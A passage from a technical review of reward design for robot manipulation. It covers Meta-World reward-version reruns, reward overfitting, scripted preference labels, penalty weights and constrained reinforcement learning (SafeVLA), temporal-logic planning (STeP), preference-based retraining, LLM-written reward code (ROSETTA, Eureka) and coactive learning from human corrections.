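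McLean and colleagues think this is the likely reason that every multi-task method they tested did better with V2. They also show that the value function's error was much lower with V2, but this is weak evidence because smaller rewards automatically produce smaller errors. Some V1 rewards were also faulty in themselves. The experiment changed all of this at once, so it can't separate the effect of scale from the rest.

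### The same methods, run again

The comparison below covers three methods for training one policy on many tasks. Soft Modularization (2020) lets tasks share parts of a network, PaCo (2022) combines shared and task-specific parameters, and MOORE (2024) trains a group of networks to represent the scene in different ways. The published figures come from the MOORE paper's side-by-side comparison. McLean and colleagues then ran each method ten times with each reward set. All figures are success rates in per cent.

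| Tasks and reward set | Soft Modularization | PaCo | MOORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks, as published | 71.8 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| Ten tasks, rerun with V1 | 71.4 | 26.2 | 61.4 |
| Ten tasks, rerun with V2 | 84.9 | 73.6 | 83.2 |
| Fifty tasks, as published | 61.0 | 57.3 | 72.9 |
| Fifty tasks, rerun with V1 | 60.6 | 18.6 | 61.2 |
| Fifty tasks, rerun with V2 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 65.3 |

On the ten tasks, Soft Modularization scores 84.9% and MOORE 83.2% when every method trains with the V2 reward, and Soft Modularization leads by ten points when they all train with V1. The published scores put MOORE 17 points ahead of Soft Modularization and suggest steady progress from 2020 to 2024, but they compare Soft Modularization trained with V1 against MOORE and one other method trained with V2.

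PaCo depends on the reward even more. It succeeds in 73.6% of rollouts after training on V2 and 26.2% after training on V1, a difference of 47 points. The largest gap between any two of these methods on V2 is 11 points. The robot, the objects and the definition of success were the same in both cases.

These reruns don't prove that the 2020 method is the best of the three. MOORE's rerun score is 5.5 points below its published score, and if the published score is right, MOORE still leads on ten tasks by about four points. On fifty tasks, another table in *Meta-World+* lists MOORE's V2 rerun at 72.0%, not 65.3%, which would put it six points ahead. The same table lists PaCo's published score on ten tasks as 71.6%, not 85.4%. Still, it seems safe to conclude that most of the 17-point gap came from the reward.

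Results can be hard to reproduce when researchers don't record which version of Meta-World they used. PCGrad, an older method, had a published success rate of 90% on ten tasks, but McLean and colleagues got only 70.5%. They suspect that the original experiments used a version that no longer exists.

The change affects some methods much less than others. MAML, which trains a policy to adapt quickly to new tasks, did about equally well with either reward set. RL², which has the same aim, did much worse with V1, probably because its policy takes past rewards as input and nobody had rescaled them.

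The current release of Meta-World lets users choose V1 or V2. McLean and colleagues also advise researchers to report which version they used and to run older methods themselves instead of copying published numbers. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues had already done this in 2021. Their scores didn't match the original paper's, but they trained both the standard policy and their own on V2, so the comparison between the two was fair.

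### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Using the same reward for every method removes one source of bias but can leave another, because designers usually tune the reward by running a particular algorithm on it. V2's designers wanted PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, to learn every task within 20 million steps. If PPO struggled with a task, they could add terms to the reward until it did well enough. They also multiplied the rewards by ten, which seemed to help PPO. PPO eventually reached a success rate of about 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. This tuning made the benchmark usable, but tuning with a different algorithm might have produced different rewards.

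Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, call this problem reward overfitting. In a survey of 24 experts, 92% said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. To define overfitting, let M(r, D) be the average true performance of policies trained with reward r, where D is a set of algorithms and settings. Let D₁ be the part of D that the designer tried. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

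M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

In other words, r₁ wins with the algorithms the designer tried and loses over the wider range.

The test environment is a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps per rollout and should be not hungry for as many of them as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

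Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. They then changed either the algorithm's discount factor or its learning rate and ranked the rewards again. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated, with Kendall's τ between 0.04 and 0.12. One reward led to about 12,600 well-fed steps over training with a discount factor of 0.99, and about 94,300 with a factor of 0.8.

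Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. For 107 expert-written rewards, τ between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Each score was an average of only ten runs, so random variation would lower these correlations somewhat. It can't explain the most extreme cases, though, because the researchers repeated those many more times and the differences remained.

They also watched 30 people design a reward for this task. The participants were mostly PhD students, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. They tried about four rewards each, on average.

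To check for overfitting, Booth and colleagues selected the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts. They ran all of these participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a rejected reward did much better than the submitted one with at least one of the algorithms. One participant rejected a reward that led to about 138,000 well-fed steps with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that led to about 1,000. Requiring a difference with only one of the three algorithms is a fairly lenient test, but it matches what happens when another researcher uses a published reward with a different algorithm.

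Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) made the more basic mistake of writing a reward whose best policy, in at least some layouts, was not the best policy for the task. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and 1 for being neither. An agent with this reward does best by standing at the water and drinking for ever, because it collects 0.3 at almost every step and avoids the penalties it might incur on the way to the food. Popov and colleagues' robot arm kept hold of its brick for much the same reason. Each of the participant's four numbers looks reasonable as a judgement of how good that situation is, and most participants (83%) judged situations one at a time like this. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up.

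None of this involved a robot, so the percentages don't carry over directly to manipulation, where the problem could well be worse. The grid-world reward has only four numbers to adjust, and the participants didn't need to adjust any of them because every available algorithm could learn from a reward of 1 for being fed. Most manipulation rewards have more terms, and the robot often can't learn without them.

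Overfitting favours whichever method the researcher was developing. Someone who adjusts a reward until a new algorithm works, and then runs an older algorithm on the same reward, has tuned the task only for the new one. Experiments that remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it helps have the same problem, since performance may drop only because the researcher tuned the reward with that component in place.

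*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests comparing methods on tasks that the older method's authors chose, a precaution that takes little extra work. Presumably they tuned their algorithm well for those tasks, so any bias works against the new method. A more thorough option is to test each reward with many algorithms and settings. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* does this with three algorithms, 18 combinations of settings and ten random seeds, or 540 training runs per reward. That is practical for small problems, but McLean and colleagues report six hours for one run on ten Meta-World tasks. At that rate, testing one reward would take a single graphics processor about four and a half months.

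Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the real goal and once to help a particular algorithm learn. Benchmarks would then grade every method on the first definition and let researchers change the second. Meta-World already checks success separately from the training reward, so a high return without success doesn't improve a method's success rate. But if each team wrote its own training reward, a comparison would measure the team's skill at writing rewards as well as its algorithm.

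### Grading a learned reward by the coded one

Learning the reward from people's choices between clips, as Christiano and colleagues did, is meant to avoid the faults of hand-written reward code. In many experiments on these methods, however, a script replaces the people and picks the clip with the higher total under a coded reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for such methods, that earlier work had relied on scripts that never make a mistake. The tests of PEBBLE, a leading method at the time, used such a script.

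*B-Pref* adds scripts with human-like weaknesses. One picks the wrong clip 10% of the time, one gives more weight to the end of a clip, and others skip pairs in which both clips are poor or call close pairs a tie. Another chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on the two totals R₁ and R₂:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂))

A higher β makes the script more consistent. PEBBLE and an older method both did fairly well with the accurate scripts but often did badly with the two that could give wrong labels. *RIME* (2024), a later method designed to handle wrong labels, uses the same kinds of script.

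These scripts all choose between clips based on the coded reward, though some make errors. In one 30-step clip of the cup task, the robot carries the cup over the laptop and waits at the shelf for the last ten steps, for a total distance reward of −5. In another, it goes around the laptop, for a total of −7.5. The perfect script always picks the route over the laptop, and the random one with β = 1 picks it 92% of the time, choosing the detour only by chance and not because of the laptop. A method that learns perfectly from either script will therefore learn to carry the cup over the laptop.

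The grading is also circular. For walking robots, Lee and colleagues divide the method's average coded reward by the average that ordinary reinforcement learning gets when it trains on the coded reward directly. A method meant to repair a faulty reward therefore scores lower wherever it departs from that reward, even if the departure is an improvement. For manipulation, they use Meta-World's success rate, which is more neutral because it neither penalizes nor rewards a robot for avoiding the laptop.

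Some researchers explicitly aim for learned rewards that are close to the coded one. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward similar to the one experts wrote by hand "should therefore be preferred". More cautiously, it also proposes that if a new reward differs greatly from the old one, engineers should inspect the cases where the two disagree before deploying it. In those cases, a person might side with either reward.

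A learned reward can also exaggerate a preference in the coded one. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross an empty square as quickly as possible. With their way of choosing clips, the learned reward discouraged detours more strongly than the coded reward did, and the agent learned faster. Discouraging detours more strongly helps in an empty square but would not help on a desk with a laptop in the way.

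### When a person gives the labels

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, did use comparisons from real people. PEBBLE had needed up to 50,000 scripted comparisons for some Meta-World tasks, far more than anyone would answer. Hejna and Sadigh first trained a reward model on ten other tasks, which cut the comparisons needed for a new task by a factor of 20. That first stage still used about 1.5 million scripted labels.

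One expert who knew both the method and the benchmarks then trained policies for closing a window, closing a door and two simpler simulated tasks. Hejna and Sadigh counted a label as correct if it agreed with the coded reward, and they describe the expert as relatively accurate by this standard. They also compared four people who each gave 48 labels per policy on a task where a simple two-jointed arm reaches for a target. Their method performed well until agreement with the coded reward fell below 75%, and then its performance declined.

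When the task is to reach a target, people's agreement with the reward code mostly measures human error. In other tasks, a person might disagree with the code because the code is wrong, but the same count would still record that disagreement as incorrect.

The person also had trouble comparing the clips. These methods often select the pairs for which their reward models' predictions differ most, and many of those pairs looked identical to the person. A script can always tell such clips apart because it compares exact totals. Hejna and Sadigh let the person skip hard pairs and chose more of the pairs at random. With the pre-trained model, the person skipped fewer pairs and agreed with the code more often in the window and door tasks, probably because the robot was already interacting with objects and its attempts were easier to tell apart.

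PEBBLE never learned to close the window from the person's labels, but it made some progress with the door. Hejna and Sadigh suggest this is because a robot can close the door just by slamming its arm into it. Their own pre-trained model encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, and they list this task as one where pre-training may have restricted the reward model too much.

They are right by the benchmark's standard, because Meta-World counts a success when the object is close enough to its goal position, however it got there. Most people would rather have the robot that uses the handle. The evidence is thin, with one person and two runs per method, and it doesn't show whether that person approved of slamming. But it is a clear example of how a success rate could favour the worse behaviour, even when a human gives the labels.

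### What scripted labels can test

Lee and colleagues defend scripts by arguing that human labels are too slow for testing many versions of an algorithm, and that nobody knows a person's true reward function, so there would be nothing exact to measure against. The first point is hard to dispute, since 50,000 comparisons at five seconds each would take 69 hours, and *B-Pref* repeats each experiment ten times. Scripts also give every method the same teacher, which people can't do.

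Scripted labels can show that one algorithm needs fewer comparisons than another to recover a preference, or copes better with mistakes, since it hardly matters for those questions whose preference it is. But they can't show that an algorithm would learn to protect a laptop that the coded reward ignores.

Even the exact measurement is less reliable than it sounds. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, examine the two usual ways of scoring a learned reward when the true one is known. One measures how close the learned weights are to the true weights, for instance by the angle between them. The other measures how much true reward the robot gets when it plans with the learned weights. In their example, a vehicle trades off path length against jerk, the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and two methods have produced slightly different estimates:

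| Learned weights | Alignment with true weights | True reward lost, first destination | True reward lost, second destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

The two estimates have equal alignment scores, but the first is better for one destination and the second for the other. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that both kinds of measure can be arbitrarily misleading in the worst case. In simulations of navigation, driving and a robot arm serving drinks, the average correlation between alignment and true reward was only 0.41 to 0.45. For the robot arm, the reward in one scene correlated fairly well with the reward in another (0.80 on average), but the correlation was sometimes negative. Testing in several scenes helps, and scripts make this easy to do.

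Scripts could also test whether a method learns missing criteria. A script could label behavior using a reward that subtracts points for crossing the laptop, while the method under test started from a reward without that penalty. Grading by the fuller reward would show whether the method had learned the extra criterion. However, the learned reward model would need the laptop's position as an input, and Meta-World's 39-number observation has room for only two objects. The researchers would also have to think of the laptop first. To find criteria that nobody has thought of, people have to give the labels. People also have to judge the trained robot, because the standard success check would still pass a robot that slams the door.

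## Coding the missing criteria: penalties, constraints and generated reward code

Once a designer has identified a missing criterion and found a way to measure it, they still have to decide how much weight to give it relative to finishing the task. The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from the reward, as SoftGym does for spilled water.

### Choosing a penalty weight

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering the cup and loses w points times the fraction of the water it spills. A fast carry succeeds 95% of the time and spills 20% of the water on average. A slow carry succeeds 90% of the time and spills 1%. The robot can also refuse to move. The expected rewards are

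fast: 9.5 − 0.2w
slow: 9 − 0.01w
no movement: 0

| Weight w | Fast | Slow | No movement | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 8.99 | 0 | Fast |
| 3 | 8.9 | 8.97 | 0 | Slow |
| 100 | −10.5 | 8 | 0 | Slow |
| 1,000 | −190.5 | −1 | 0 | No movement |

The fast carry scores highest when w is below about 2.6, and the slow carry scores highest from there up to 900. Above 900, the robot does best by leaving the cup where it is. The weight sets how much spilled water counts against a delivery. At w = 2.6, the penalty for emptying the whole cup onto the desk is about a quarter of the reward for a delivery.

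The range from 2.6 to 900 is wide, but it applies only when the robot has two ways to carry a cup, and a real robot has more. If a medium carry succeeds 94% of the time and spills 5%, it wins for any weight between 0.7 and 10. A programmer who picks 5 then gets the medium carry and one who picks 20 does not, though neither weight looks obviously wrong beforehand.

The penalty can also keep the robot from learning the task. Early in training, a robot that delivers the cup 5% of the time and spills half the water receives an average reward of 0.5 − 0.5w. At w = 3 that is −1, so keeping still scores higher, even though the same weight would make a skilled robot choose the slow carry. The learning algorithm may settle on keeping still and never learn that carrying the cup can earn a positive reward.

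The effect of a weight also depends on the rest of the reward. Raising the reward for a delivery from 10 to 100 moves the two thresholds to 26 and 9,000, so a weight of 3 no longer prevents the fast carry. The penalty's effect also differs between tasks, as Balaji and colleagues found when they subtracted damage from the reward.

### Limits instead of weights

Most people would find it easier to name an acceptable amount of spilling than a value for w. Constrained reinforcement learning lets them do this. The designer sets a limit, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that respect it:

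maximise average success, subject to average spill ≤ 5%

A common way to solve this is to use a penalty whose weight changes during training. This weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. After each round of training, the algorithm updates it:

λ ← λ + η(average spill − 0.05), but never below 0

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while the robot is below it.

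Suppose η = 1, λ starts at zero, and the robot always finds the better of the fast and slow carries. It begins with the fast carry, which is 15 points over the limit, so λ rises by 0.15 per round. After 18 rounds λ is 2.70, and the slow carry is now better. The slow carry is 4 points under the limit, so λ falls by 0.04 per round until the fast carry is better again. From then on λ stays around 2.6, the value at which the two carries tie, and the robot uses the fast carry in about 21% of rounds.

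This mixture correctly solves the problem as stated. A policy that randomly picks the fast carry 21% of the time spills 5% of the water on average and succeeds in 91% of attempts, slightly more than the slow carry alone. But about one trip in five spills a fifth of the cup. A robot that loses 5% of the water on every trip meets the same limit on average spillage, though the owner of the laptop may not consider the two robots equivalent.

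The designer can reduce the problem by limiting how often the robot spills too much. For instance, the cost could be 1 for any rollout that spills more than 5% of the water and 0 otherwise, with an average limit of 0.01. If every fast carry spills 20% and no slow carry spills more than 5%, the robot can use the fast carry on at most 1% of trips. However, this cost treats spilling 6% of the water as being as bad as spilling all of it.

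### Training a VLA under a limit

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from SafeVLA-Bench, applied this method to a vision-language-action model. A simulated mobile robot has to find an object in a house, pick one up from a surface in front of it, or do both in turn. The robot starts with a policy learned by imitation.

The researchers wrote code to detect five kinds of hazard:

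- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight corner
- hitting an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see
- damaging or displacing fragile items near the target
- knocking down something precarious, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

The robot receives a penalty of 1 for each violation. If the hazard depends only on the current state and action, the robot receives the penalty at every time step in which the hazard occurs. If the hazard depends on a sequence of events, the robot receives the penalty once, at the end of the sequence.

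For comparison, they used FLaRe, a method that retrains the policy for success alone, and a version of FLaRe with a fixed penalty for violations. They set the cost limit at 20% of FLaRe's cost. The table gives the success rate and the average cost per rollout:

| Method | Find | Pick up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
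| FLaRe with fixed penalty | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |

Across the three tasks, SafeVLA's safety cost is 84% lower than FLaRe's, and its average success rate is 81%, compared with FLaRe's 78%. At least in these tasks, the robot became safer without succeeding less often. The fixed penalty did much worse: it reduced success in two tasks and didn't lower the safety cost at all in the pickup task.

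Zhang and colleagues also tried several other fixed penalties, and none that met the cost limit matched SafeVLA's success rate. In theory, a fixed penalty equal to the multiplier's final value should permit the same best policy. The multiplier is more practical because nobody has to guess this value, and it can start low and grow as the robot improves.

The limit is set relative to a careless robot, so a robot can meet it without being careful by ordinary standards. In the longest task, SafeVLA still incurs a safety cost of about 8 per attempt. Some of that may be one long scrape counted at every step, but few people would accept even that each time a robot fetched a cup.

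The limit applies only to the average cost, so the worst rollouts need to be checked separately. Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA eliminated rollouts with a cost above 10, and that its worst rollout had one thirty-fifth the cost of FLaRe's worst. The first result is very unlikely to hold for the longest task, where the average cost is already 8. In another test, unfamiliar goals and instructions made the robots fail almost every time. SafeVLA's average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe, because SafeVLA tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop.

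The training scenes mattered as much as the constraint. When the researchers used the same method to train in simple one-room scenes without the hazards, the safety cost in the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. A robot that never encounters a fragile object in training has no violations to learn from. The constraint also covers only the five coded hazards, which do not include spilling.

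*ShieldVLA* (2026) describes policies trained with a limit on average cost as often either still breaking the rules or being too cautious. Its method estimates whether the robot can still avoid a violation from its current state. If it can, training maximises the reward, but near unsafe states, training teaches recovery instead. Across five benchmarks, this reduced safety cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points compared with SafeVLA. An AI model scores safety by judging images against a rubric, so the safety results also depend on that model's judgement.

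*VLSA* (2025) leaves the policy unchanged and adds a layer that enforces constraints while the robot runs, on the grounds that training can only make violations less likely. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the constraint during training and uses a video-generating model to predict future safety costs, so the robot can learn partly from predicted mistakes.

### Requirements that steer the robot

The signal temporal logic (STL) formulas in earlier sections grade a rollout after or during the attempt. A robot can also use them to choose its actions. For the cup, the formula might be

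always (cup at least 20 cm from laptop)
and always (tilt at most 15°)
and at some point (cup within 30 mm of the mark)

*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses formulas like this one. A language model, GPT-5.4, translates the instruction into a formula using predicates from a fixed library. A program then splits the formula into stages, such as picking up the cup and placing it. Every stage keeps all the "always" requirements, so the one about the laptop still applies after the grasp.

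For each stage, a planner finds a path without collisions. A controller follows the path and reconsiders its actions ten times a second. It looks 1.6 seconds ahead and chooses the actions that minimise

distance from the planned path + effort − λρ

where ρ is the predicted robustness score and λ is a fixed weight. The robot can therefore leave the planned path if that increases its margin. If the score for a safety requirement falls too low, or a deadline passes, the language model receives a log of what happened and revises the plan.

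The formula states a strict requirement, but the controller still uses a weight to trade the score against effort and distance from the path. The controller also works mostly on whichever requirement has the lowest score, even when the scores are in different units.

To test the system, Torshizi and colleagues built LIBERO-Constrained, which adds requirements to LIBERO tasks in 49 combinations. The robot may have to stay out of a region, leave an object untouched, wait before acting or finish a stage by a deadline. A rollout is a safe success if it completes the task and meets every requirement.

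| System | Completed the task | Broke a requirement | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 35% | 53% | 14% |
| Language model writes a cost function | 27% | 55% | 20% |
| STeP | 88% | 20% | 80% |

SmolVLA chooses its actions from camera images, whereas STeP read the objects' positions directly from the simulator, which is a large advantage when the requirement is to stay a certain distance from something. The second row is a fairer comparison because that system has the same kind of planner and controller, but its language model writes a cost function for the controller to minimise, whereas STeP's writes a formula. However, that system completed only 27% of the tasks, so much of its difficulty was with the tasks themselves, not only the added requirements.

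The results also appear to come from one attempt per combination, so STeP's 80% would mean 39 out of 49. On ordinary LIBERO tasks, STeP succeeded 82% of the time, well below the 97% that π0.5's developers report. That gap matters because a home robot would presumably spend most of its time on ordinary tasks.

Torshizi and colleagues also tested STeP on a real arm in four tasks, which involved avoiding regions, sorting, sharing a workspace and handling fragile objects. STeP had more safe successes than the cost-function version in every task, with the largest gain, 45 percentage points, for fragile objects.

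The system can only require what its fixed library has predicates for. If the library has none for spilling, the language model can't add one, even if the instruction clearly mentions spilling. The controller also predicts only the robot's movement and assumes that the rest of the scene won't change for the next 1.6 seconds. This assumption is reasonable for a laptop, but not for water in a cup or a person's hand, which can move on their own.

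### Retraining on pairs of successes

STeP needs its formula every time the robot acts. Fan and colleagues instead used the SafeVLA-Bench rules to improve a policy that then runs without them. They worked with π0.5 on ten LIBERO tasks that involve moving a black bowl to a plate. The policy already succeeded almost every time, so its success rate could hardly improve.

They ran the policy eight times from each of 200 starting states. Of the 1,600 rollouts, 1,577 succeeded, but 202 of those successes broke a safety rule, nearly always by moving another object more than 5 mm. They then matched safe and unsafe successes that began in the same state, which gave 607 pairs.

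They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that originated with language models. Let D₊ be the change in the policy's error at reproducing the safe rollout, compared with a frozen copy of the original policy, and let D₋ be the same for the unsafe rollout. Training reduces

ln(1 + exp(β(D₊ − D₋)))

plus a term for the policy's error on the safe rollout. The first part gets smaller as the policy becomes better at reproducing the safe motion than the unsafe one. β sets how strongly this difference counts.

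Both rollouts in a pair complete the task, which is an advantage over a penalty because nobody has to decide how much a displaced object should count against a delivery.

Fan and colleagues compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the policy simply copies selected rollouts. Each result comes from 200 test rollouts, with new starting states but the same ten tasks:

| Retraining | Success rate | Rollouts without a violation |
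|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 85.0% |
| Copy random successes | 99.0% | 84.0% |
| Copy random safe successes | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| Copy safe successes, with extra from the two worst tasks | 99.5% | 88.0% |
| Pairs, first run | 100.0% | 94.5% |
| Pairs, second run | 97.0% | 89.5% |
| Pairs, third run | 99.0% | 88.5% |
| Pairs, average | 98.7% | 90.8% |

The best run removed almost two thirds of the violations, but the third run removed only 7 of 30. All three runs were safer than the original policy, and success fell by less than one percentage point on average. The 94.5% figure alone gives too favourable a picture.

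Copying safe successes helped much less. Only about one success in eight was unsafe, so removing the unsafe ones barely changed the training data. A pair highlights the difference between two attempts with the same start and outcome.

Pairs can only teach the robot to prefer something it already does sometimes. From three starting states in one task, all of the policy's successes were unsafe, so there were no safe ones to pair them with. The study also covers only one policy and mostly one kind of violation. It shows that safety labels from code can make a policy disturb fewer objects in familiar tasks, but not whether they would also work for force or tilt, or in a new kitchen.

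### Reward code written by language models

All these methods need somebody to write the rules, and language models can now write some of them. *Text2Reward* (2023) turns a goal such as "push the chair to the marked position" and a compact Python description of the environment into code for a dense reward. Eureka, from about the same time, adds a loop in which the language model writes a reward, receives a summary of how training went, and revises the code, according to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026). More recent systems can revise the code without retraining a policy each time, or write it from video demonstrations.

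This saves a lot of work, but it still requires a way to choose the best generated reward. Srivastava, Wang and colleagues explain in *ROSETTA* that Eureka relies on a known "fitness function" for this. If that function is the ordinary success rate, the search ignores anything the success rate doesn't measure. In the cup example, one candidate reward might penalise spilling sensibly and lead to the slow carry, while another ignores spilling and leads to the fast one. The search would keep the second because the fast carry has a success rate of 95%, compared with 90% for the slow one.

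ROSETTA replaces the fixed measure with the reaction of a person, who watches the robot and comments in ordinary language, for instance that it moves too fast. One language model identifies what the comment refers to and plans the reward in stages, and another writes the code. For the speed complaint, the code subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the speed exceeded a limit. The system then trains policies on up to three versions of the reward, and the person picks a favourite.

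The researchers tested it with 116 comments in five simulated settings with balls, cubes, bins and a drawer. The policies succeeded 87% of the time on average, and after 86% of the comments, people were more satisfied than before. The satisfaction figure is better evidence than the success rate, because the generated code also defines success, so a policy can score highly at the wrong task if the model misinterprets the comment. People chose the policy with the highest success rate only 66% of the time, which supports the need to ask them.

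Srivastava and colleagues also compared ROSETTA with Eureka and Text2Reward after one round of comments, and people preferred ROSETTA's results overall. Eureka and Text2Reward, which were designed for several rounds of feedback on a fixed goal, did about as well as ROSETTA when the comment only corrected how the robot performed the same task.

### Omitted and badly weighted terms

Like a hand-written reward, a generated one can omit a criterion because the simulator doesn't measure it. The prompt in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (2024) allows the model to use only variables already in the environment's code. If there is no variable for spilled water, the model can't penalise spilling, even if it has learned that people dislike it. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes the general problem, in which code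 computes the reward correctly from the available variables but still doesn't match the intended behaviour.

Models can also choose the right quantities and combine them badly. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a walking experiment in which a language model selected forward speed, upright posture and height. But its reward penalized any speed above 1 m/s and any height above 1.2 m, although the task treats neither as a fault. The researchers deliberately left the code unrevised, so this shows what a model's first draft can look like rather than the best it can do.

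In *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024) treat the first draft of a reward as imprecise. A language model proposes the quantities in the reward and their initial weights, and also ranks the robot's attempts. The system then adjusts the weights until the reward ranks the attempts similarly. This can correct a bad weight, but it can't add a quantity that the first draft omitted.

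One ROSETTA case resembles the cup example with w set too low. A person asked the robot to push a ball to a place beside a bin instead of picking it up. The generated reward penalised opening the gripper, but the bonus for success was larger than the penalty, so the policies with the highest success rates picked the ball up. The person preferred a policy that pushed the ball gently, even though it never got the ball to the target.

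Srivastava and colleagues also warn the model in their prompts that too strong a penalty on speed will stall the robot, and they advise a fixed upper limit on speed instead of a penalty that grows with it. They suggest setting the success bonus to a quarter of the other available reward. These are sensible rules of thumb for getting a robot to learn, but none of them reflects how bad it would be to break something.

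Errors can also carry over from one version of the reward code to the next. In one sequence, the model set the grasp target 10 cm above an apple, but the robot happened to learn the task anyway. The next version kept the wrong height, and this time the robot repeatedly reached for the apple without lowering its gripper far enough.

None of these studies measures how often generated rewards leave out a safety term or give it too little weight. The cost-function version of STeP comes closest, because its language model had the requirements and the robot still violated at least one of them in 55% of attempts, but those violations could have come from either the cost function or the controller. ROSETTA's models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, date from 2024, and current models write much better code. That should reduce mistakes like the misplaced grasp, but it won't add a missing measurement to the simulator.

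ROSETTA's 86% satisfaction also comes from a restricted set of requests. The researchers told participants to tolerate some jitter and to avoid asking for several things at once or for anything that depended on earlier events, since the reward had almost no record of those events. A request not to spill anything on the way would be difficult under the last rule unless the simulator recorded spilled water.

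The prompts also forbid the model from adding its own changes or guessing what the person might want beyond the comment. This keeps the robot's behaviour close to the request, but the reward won't discourage carrying the cup over a laptop until somebody has seen the robot do it and objected.

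## Learning the criteria from people's judgements

People often recognise bad behaviour that they would never have thought to write a rule against. Someone who watches a robot carry a cup over a laptop can object at once, without choosing a penalty or a distance limit. Designers can learn the missing criteria from reactions like this instead of coding them.

### Improving the robot's path

Jain and colleagues used coactive learning, in which the robot proposes a path, the user offers a slightly better one, and the robot updates its estimate of what the user wants. Users can pick a better path from a ranked list on a touch screen, take hold of the arm and move one point of the path, or drag that point in a simulator. They never have to demonstrate an ideal path, which is hard to do with a seven-jointed arm.

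The robot scores a path y in a context x as a weighted sum:

s(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

Here φ is a list of features (measurements of the path), and w holds a weight for each of them. The weights start at zero. When the user replaces the path y with a better one, ȳ, the robot updates them:

w ← w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

A weight goes up if the user's path has more of that feature and down if it has less.

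Seventy-five of the features describe the arm's posture, the tilt and wobble of the carried object, and its distance from surrounding surfaces. The rest describe each object near the path by its distance in three directions and whether it is directly underneath. Each of these four features has a separate weight for every pairing of properties, such as a liquid in the gripper and an electronic device nearby. Six properties make 36 pairings, and therefore 144 weights. A correction involving a cup and a laptop therefore also affects how the robot carries soup past a phone.

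Suppose the robot's path passes 5 cm from the laptop and the user moves it out to 25 cm. With distances in metres, the weight on distance from the laptop rises by 0.2. If the user also accidentally lifts the cup by 10 cm, the weight on height rises by 0.1, and later corrections have to reverse that increase.

Jain and colleagues prove that the average gap between the robot's paths and the best ones shrinks at least as fast as 1/(α√T), where T is the number of corrections and α is the share of the possible improvement that a typical correction achieves. By this bound, a user whose corrections achieve a tenth of the possible improvement may need 100 times as many corrections as a user who always gives the ideal path. The proof assumes that a weighted sum of the chosen features can express what the user wants.

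They tested the method on 35 household tasks with a PR2 robot and 16 grocery checkout tasks with a Baxter robot. The table compares how well each method's top-ranked path matched experts' ratings, where 1 is perfect. For the methods that learn, the figures are averages over 20 rounds of feedback.

| Method | Household | Checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions only | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Hand-coded preferences | 0.44 | 0.57 |
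| Learning that treats every correction as ideal | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Coactive learning | 0.85 | 0.89 |

In a separate study, five people trained the Baxter robot themselves. They gave about five corrections per task and took five and a half minutes on average. That is quick enough for a home, but the program was given every object's location and properties. A robot with only a camera would have to recognise these itself, for example that a flat grey object on a desk is electronic.

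### Pushing the arm

People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it is moving. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) treats the push as evidence of what the person wants, so the robot changes the rest of its movement. An ordinary controller treats the push as a disturbance and returns to its path when the person lets go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) develops the 2017 paper's approach.

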